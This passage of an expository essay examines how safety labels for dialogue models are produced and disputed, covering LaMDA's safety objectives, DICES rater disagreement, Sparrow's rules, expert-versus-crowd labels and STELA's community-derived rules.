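A developer can also store the split of votes and train the classifier to predict it. The training data would then show that 45% of the 27% pool objects to the "lynching tree" reply, whereas a majority vote would usually record it as safe. Aroyo and colleagues released DICES in a form that lets researchers try different aggregation rules on the same votes. LaMDA already had three votes per reply, so keeping them would have taken almost no extra work.

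Three votes give a poor estimate of how much of the pool would object to a single reply. If 45% would object, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three raters, 13 with 15 and 5 with 100. A classifier can average over many similar replies, so the three-vote splits would still be useful for training, but much less useful for checking the classifier on a particular reply. The number of raters needed also depends on the use. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that extra raters can stop helping at a different point when a model has to match the spread of votes than when it only has to rank items by how uncertain people are.

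Storing the split of votes doesn't give a minority more weight. In the two-group example, raising the Black share of the pool from 13% to 27% would change the recorded share of objections from 40% to 45%. The developer couldn't tell from either number that most Black raters objected unless it also stored who cast each vote, and those records could be used to identify raters with rare demographic profiles.

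The filter still has to send or block each reply. If every rater's vote is stored, a developer can choose a cutoff, the share of "unsafe" votes needed to block a reply, after seeing which replies it would block. The developer can also set a lower cutoff for a children's app than for a research tool. But a cutoff of 50% brings back the majority vote, and a cutoff of 10% lets a small minority block a reply, even when some of those votes were mistakes.

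## Whose norms the labeling guidelines enforce

A labeling guideline forbids the same things no matter who the raters are or how their ratings are combined. Before anyone rated a reply, Google had decided that LaMDA's safety objectives would prohibit financial advice, so raters who follow them will label a tip about retirement savings unsafe whether they are students or pensioners.

### Who wrote LaMDA's safety objectives

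Google's research team wrote the labeling guidelines. Thoppilan and colleagues describe the team as varied in discipline, culture and profession, and say that it "spent time interpreting what 'Safety' means" for a dialogue system. They don't mention any role for users, outside groups or the raters.

The team started from Google's AI Principles, the company's public commitments on AI, and cited two of them: avoiding unintended results that risk harm, and avoiding unfair bias. These became the first two headings, harm and unjust impact. The third heading combines misinformation with "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement", and neither principle obviously covers such opinions.

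The 22 rules protect quite different things, and Google's headings don't always separate them.

| What the rule protects | Examples of what it forbids | Google's heading |
|---|---|---|
| People from injury or loss | instructions for violent assault; promoting self-harm; details that enable identity theft; medical and financial advice | harm |
| Groups from hatred | comparing people to insects or disease; calling a group less intelligent; calls for domination | unjust impact |
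| Accurate information | demonstrably false theories; claims that contradict expert consensus | misinformation |
| Taste | gratuitous profanity; sexually suggestive content; gore meant to shock | harm |
| Political neutrality | positions for or against a party or candidate; divisive opinions | misinformation |

Google's guidelines class profanity as harm, so the 5,570 replies counted as unsafe for harm could include one that contains a swear word and one that explains how to poison someone. In the same paper, Thoppilan and colleagues argue that developers should measure politeness separately from safety, since a reply can be too informal without endangering anyone, but their rule against gratuitous profanity mixes the two.

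Rules against a chatbot swearing or endorsing candidates are mostly judgments about what suits a product. A company has good reasons for such rules, but people who agree that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to poison someone may disagree about them.

### Flat bans and judgment calls

Some of the objectives prohibit even excellent advice about investments, taxes, loans, insurance or medical issues. When a user asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model without safety training answered "Uranium." LaMDA told the user to see a doctor, and added that oils might soothe the infection but wouldn't cure it. A rater who applied the medical rule literally would flag this reply, one of LaMDA's better ones, even though passing it would fit the rule's apparent purpose.

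Other rules depend on the rater's judgment. Profanity breaks the rules only if it is "gratuitous", and a reply about a disaster only if it lacks "reasonable sensitivity". Two raters can agree on what these words mean and still disagree about whether they apply to a particular joke.

The rule on divisive opinions is harder to apply, because raters have to predict other people's reactions. In another published example, a user asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, and LaMDA said they should, with the same federal rights as other couples. A rater who pictures a conservative congregation will expect more disagreement than one who pictures liberal friends. The guideline exempts some political statements that belong to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but people who disagree about same-sex marriage are likely to disagree about whether it qualifies.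 LaMDA also gave an opinion when it answered "No" to a question about whether terrorist attacks can be justified, but few raters would expect that answer to start an argument.

The list of protected characteristics also leaves room for judgment. It names caste, immigration status and veteran status, among others, but not poverty, homelessness or political affiliation. The words "such as" introduce the list, so raters can add to it. One rater might label "Send them off to war!" as an unjust impact on homeless people, while another labels it as harm.

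Google also defined an unsafe utterance for participants as one that is "harmful, biased, misinformative, incomprehensible, or otherwise undesirable". The phrase "otherwise undesirable" could cover almost anything a rater dislikes.

### What Google conceded

Thoppilan and colleagues say the objectives try to capture values that social groups widely share. They caution that the objectives reflect a US context and aren't universal, and they concede that no single objective and training dataset can accommodate divergent cultural norms at the same time. Another country could use Google's method with its own rules, but norms would still diverge among groups within that country. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in lived experience can frustrate any attempt to agree on one safety measure.

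"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" calls merging all the safety objectives into a single score "a key limitation". The score gives profanity the same weight as instructions for murder, and doesn't record how bad a violation is. It also misses harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

A single score also limits what other developers can do with the classifier. Suppose a company builds a writing tool for adult novelists and wants to allow profanity but block medical advice. Lowering the safety threshold would let through more of both. Google had separate ratings under each heading, so it could have trained separate classifiers at least for harm, unjust impact and misinformation.

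### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, raters give their own views, so the results work like a detailed opinion survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, raters apply the view of whoever wrote it, so the results can train a model to enforce that view consistently. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate, but warn that if a project doesn't choose between them, its labels will serve neither purpose well.

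To show the difference, they had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 to each of three sets of instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
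| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their own opinion, and members of both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when they are told to apply criteria.

LaMDA's objectives are written as prescriptive rules that replies should never violate, but in practice only some of them guide raters closely. The flat bans resemble detailed criteria, but words such as "gratuitous" give raters little more guidance than a short definition would.

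DICES is also a mixture. Aroyo and colleagues wanted to capture diverse opinions of safety, a descriptive aim, but they asked raters specific questions about what a reply contains. Estimates of alpha for the US panel range from about 0.17 to 0.24, close to the values for the two low-agreement groups in the Twitter experiment. That suggests many DICES raters relied on their own views, though the tasks differ and accidental ticks on a 16-question form also reduce agreement.

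### Consistency against representation

One argument for a uniform rule is accountability. Anyone can read and challenge a written rule, including people who never rated anything, which isn't possible with the private standards of 116 crowdworkers. A clear rule is also fairer to users, because the treatment of a reply depends less on which three people rated it. When raters disagree about a prescriptive rule, the developer learns that someone misapplied it or that it needs rewriting.

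Companies can be held accountable for their labeling guidelines only if the guidelines are public. Röttger and colleagues point out that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021. Google published LaMDA's objectives but described the list as illustrative.

The main argument against relying on a uniform rule is that recruiting a varied panel may diversify only how the rule is interpreted. Suppose people in a low-income neighborhood would like a chatbot to explain which loan is cheaper, because they can't afford an adviser. If Google recruits raters there and they follow a guideline that treats financial advice as unsafe, they will mark the explanation unsafe. Their labels will match everyone else's, and the high agreement will hide that they would have chosen a different rule.

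The DICES form gave raters slightly more freedom by including an "other" option in every question for safety concerns the form didn't cover. It had no equivalent option for raters who thought a rule shouldn't count. A rater who considered mild profanity harmless could either answer "yes" against their own judgment or "no" against the question's wording.

A descriptive guideline would reveal these views, but a developer would still have to decide what to do with them. If 40% of people want loan advice and 60% consider it dangerous, the filter must either send or block the reply. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that writes the rules alone and cites its varied rater pool as evidence that the rules reflect society.

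Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse raters even for prescriptive work, because guidelines can't cover every case and biases persist even in the cases they do cover. If they are right, the makeup of a panel should matter more for judgment calls than for flat bans. Researchers could test this with DICES, which includes each rater's answer to every question. If groups differed as much over whether a reply gave financial advice as over whether it was insensitive, the gaps would more likely come from raters filling in the form carelessly or literally than from their values.

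### DeepMind tries narrower rules

DeepMind, then a separate lab owned by Google's parent company, tested more specific rules on a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules and had raters consider each one separately. Several include exceptions that LaMDA's objectives lack. Sparrow may not give medical advice, but it may discuss biology and medicine in general and should suggest asking a doctor. Most of LaMDA's answer about the kidney infection would pass under that rule.

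Two raters independently judged each of 1,078 conversations against the specific rules and a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement (alpha) was 0.53 on whether a reply broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is real, but it is much smaller than in the Twitter experiment. Agreement remained low on subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions (small, often unintended slights).

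Specific rules also miss some harms. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. But people given this broad instruction rarely provoked financial advice, although it was on the list of harms they were shown. LaMDA's adversarial writers had a similar list and a similarly broad task, so some of LaMDA's rules may have had few examples in the training data.

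The Sparrow experiment also shows that a developer does not have to merge the rules into one score. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that scored each rule separately ranked the violating conversation as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only on an overall label. Separate scores also let developers change the weight of each rule later without collecting new labels.

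The developer still largely controlled how the rules were written. Glaese and colleagues drew on academic lists of harms, consulted an in-house lawyer about medical, legal and financial advice, and based their conspiracy-theory rule on Wikipedia's page on the subject. *Desired behaviors*, a critique of the ethics of alignment research, describes how such choices spread between companies. It traces the common goals of "helpful, honest, and harmless" to Anthropic researchers, who justified them partly as simple and memorable, and notes that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted them with small changes.

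Sparrow's raters were a narrower group than LaMDA's in some respects. DeepMind recruited only UK residents with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. Of the raters, 81% were White and 3% were 65 or over. They practiced on five to ten examples with the researchers' answers and explanations, and DeepMind used ratings only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. This screening is sensible for a prescriptive guideline, but it also selects raters who interpret the rules as their authors do.

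Glaese and colleagues published agreement figures for their rules, which Google hadn't done for LaMDA's safety labels. But they reported agreement and demographics separately, so readers can't tell whether different groups of raters applied the rules differently. They also acknowledged a larger problem, that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They wrote that developers must therefore address who controls the rules, whether affected people share that control, and whether they can see which rules are in force.

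### When the experts are stricter than the crowd

DICES-350 allows a direct comparison between people who write guidelines and people who apply them. Its gold labels come from Google's trust and safety experts, "who define rater guidelines" and oversee safety evaluations. Aroyo and colleagues report that the gold label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

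Google had aimed to draw half the conversations from those already labeled unsafe. If the gold labels follow that split, the percentages translate into roughly these numbers:

| | Crowd majority: safe | Crowd majority: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: unsafe | 105 | 70 |
| Expert: safe | 161 | 14 |

The crowd would then have rejected 60% of the experts' "unsafe" labels, even though a single "yes" anywhere on the form was enough to make a rater's verdict "unsafe".

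Expert knowledge may explain part of the gap. People who review harmful text professionally will recognize coded insults or risky advice that others miss. The experts also know what their own rules were meant to cover. In a purely prescriptive project, their reading is correct by definition, so the 105 conversations show that the guideline failed to convey it.

The misunderstandings that Oesterling and colleagues found, such as blaming the chatbot for what the user had said, make the crowd stricter than the experts. They could help explain the 14 conversations where the crowd was stricter, but not the 105 where the experts were.

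The experts may also have been applying a stricter policy than the form conveyed, or reflecting their employer's caution. A company risks bad publicity when its chatbot says something offensive, and its safety team has to answer for it, whereas hardly anyone notices when a filter blocks a harmless reply. Crowdworkers have no such reason to lean toward "unsafe". This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the vote totals whether it or greater expertise accounts for the difference.

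In the whole LaMDA corpus, the original raters labeled only 13.5% of replies unsafe. If experts had called the same share unsafe, and the crowd had responded to each kind of reply as in the table, the crowd would have passed replies that experts rejected in about 8% of cases and rejected replies that experts passed in about 7%. The lopsided split of 30% to 4% therefore depends heavily on how many "unsafe" conversations Google chose for the sample, but the crowd's rejection of most of the experts' "unsafe" labels does not.

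Majority voting widens the gap. About 33% of individual crowd verdicts were "unsafe", but according to the table, the majority called only 24% of conversations unsafe. In some of the 105 conversations, 45% of the crowd could have agreed with the expert.

DICES-350 also includes the experts' stated reasons for their ratings, which could help separate these explanations. If the reasons for the 105 labels mostly cite meanings that an ordinary reader would miss, expert knowledge is the likelier cause. Reasons that cite policies missing from the form would suggest stricter rules.

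Labels don't necessarily reflect the norms of the experts who wrote the guideline. Google trained LaMDA's filter on crowdworkers' votes, so it enforced Google's rules as the workers understood them. If those workers differed from the experts in the same way as the DICES panel did, the filter was more permissive than the people responsible for the policy would have wanted.

### Experts who disagree with each other

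A gold label would settle such disputes more convincingly if experts reliably agreed. For DICES-350, one expert gave each rating and a pool of five then verified it. People are more likely to accept an existing answer than to reach the same one on their own, so this procedure can't show how much the experts would have disagreed if they had rated independently.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected independent judgments from three certified psychiatrists, who rated 360 replies from four language models. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practicing together, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

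Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing behavior related to attention deficit disorder.

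The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of replies a 2 because the replies didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but the rule was also ambiguous. If it had required every reply to state that it comes from an AI, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more. But whoever wrote that requirement would have been choosing the first psychiatrist's standard, and the resulting agreement wouldn't show that the second had been wrong.

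Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, and the correlations were low partly because the replies' scores were so similar. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three. The paper also defines 5 on the harm scales as the best score in the methods section but as the most harmful in the results. The psychiatrist who was strict about limits averaged over 4.7 on those scales, and so could have seen either great danger in the replies or almost none. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that replacing crowdworkers with a few experts would produce a neutral standard.

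### Guidelines that change during the work

By 2025, thousands of contractors at GlobalLogic and other firms were rating Google's chatbot Gemini. According to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, most of GlobalLogic's raters were in the United States and worked on English-language content. If so, the reliance on American raters that Google acknowledged for LaMDA had continued at one of its main suppliers.

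In September 2025, The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* drew on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. One said that raters either received very little information or had guidelines that changed too quickly to enforce consistently. She didn't know where her ratings went or what they were for. Her job, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, was to compare two replies to a prompt, choose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rate any violations.

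Disagreement is harder to interpret when the guidelines change. Suppose a rule forbids a chatbot from repeating a slur in January, but a new version allows it in March when the user asks about the word's history. (This example is invented, but The Guardian did report that guardrails on hate speech were loosened.) A rater who labels the same reply "unsafe" in January and "safe" in March has followed instructions but will look inconsistent in the data. If younger raters were more likely to have joined after the change, they will also look more tolerant of slurs than older raters. To avoid these mistakes, a dataset needs to record which version of the guidelines each rater used.

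Frequent changes also weaken the case for uniform rules, since neither raters nor the public can hold a company to a rule it has already changed. Some revision is still desirable, because raters' questions reveal gaps and new products create new risks. Thoppilan and colleagues expected LaMDA's rules to change as understanding improved.

The press accounts come from a few workers, at a time when contractors were disputing their pay and conditions. They are good evidence that some raters struggled with changing instructions, but they don't show how common the problem was or how it affected Gemini. They also aren't evidence of how LaMDA's raters worked several years earlier.

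### Drawing rules from communities

Both Google and DeepMind had said that affected communities should help shape the rules. DeepMind tried one way of doing this between December 2022 and March 2023. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) recruited 44 Americans from four groups: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians. Three of the researchers had also worked on Sparrow.

The researchers first asked specialists in online abuse for themes relevant to each group, then used a language model to generate conversations on those themes. In eight focus groups, participants discussed whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate and what it should have said instead. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a complaint that one answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental. After merging similar rules and having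 specialists check them against the participants' comments, they had 38 rules.

Bergman and colleagues compared these with the rules for Sparrow, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, and sorted them all into ten categories, four of which are in the table.

| Share of each set | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 31% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Being impartial | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
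| Being helpful | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Being factual | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |

*A rule could count in more than one category.*

STELA's participants also wanted a different kind of political neutrality from LaMDA's. Google's objectives for LaMDA discouraged opinions that might cause strong disagreement. The STELA rules call for several perspectives on social and political issues, and a clear statement when the facts strongly favor one side. A reply could follow the STELA rules and still anger many people, which might violate Google's objectives.

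The focus groups also noticed problems that LaMDA's objectives don't clearly cover. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first said the user would probably qualify, then said the user wouldn't because of five years spent working as a software engineer. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that could discourage someone from applying. The reply contains no slur, threat or dangerous advice, and a rater applying LaMDA's 22 rules might well have passed it.

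The small share of rules about harm is weaker evidence about what communities want. Bergman and colleagues left out very toxic replies, both to spare the participants and because ambiguous replies produced better discussions. People who see few threats or dangerous instructions have little reason to propose rules against them. Counting rules also doesn't measure their importance, since one rule against encouraging suicide may matter more than five about tone.

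The researchers also kept a good deal of control. *CALMA* (2025), a paper on identifying which values matter to a community, points out that STELA's participants evaluated conversations that researchers had selected, on themes set in advance. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants did not propose rules directly or have to reach a consensus. The study had nine to 12 people from each community, so it could reveal concerns that developers had missed but not measure how common those concerns were. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a paper on healthcare chatbots, goes somewhat further by having community members work with specialists to create the evaluation categories and judgments.

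Bergman and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot trained on their rules would cause less harm. They note that raters would still interpret the rules through their own backgrounds, so a company that adopted the rules would also need to consider who its raters are. For instance, a rule against speaking disrespectfully of a group's customs is of little use if none of the raters know those customs.

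Community rules can also conflict with each other or with the law. Bergman and colleagues had outside specialists review the full set against legal standards, human rights principles and safety practice, and the specialists found some tensions. The researchers left the specialists' recommendations out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect what participants had said. A company releasing a chatbot would have to resolve the conflicts. Bergman and colleagues suggest going back to the communities, deferring to other stakeholders such as subject-matter experts, or both.
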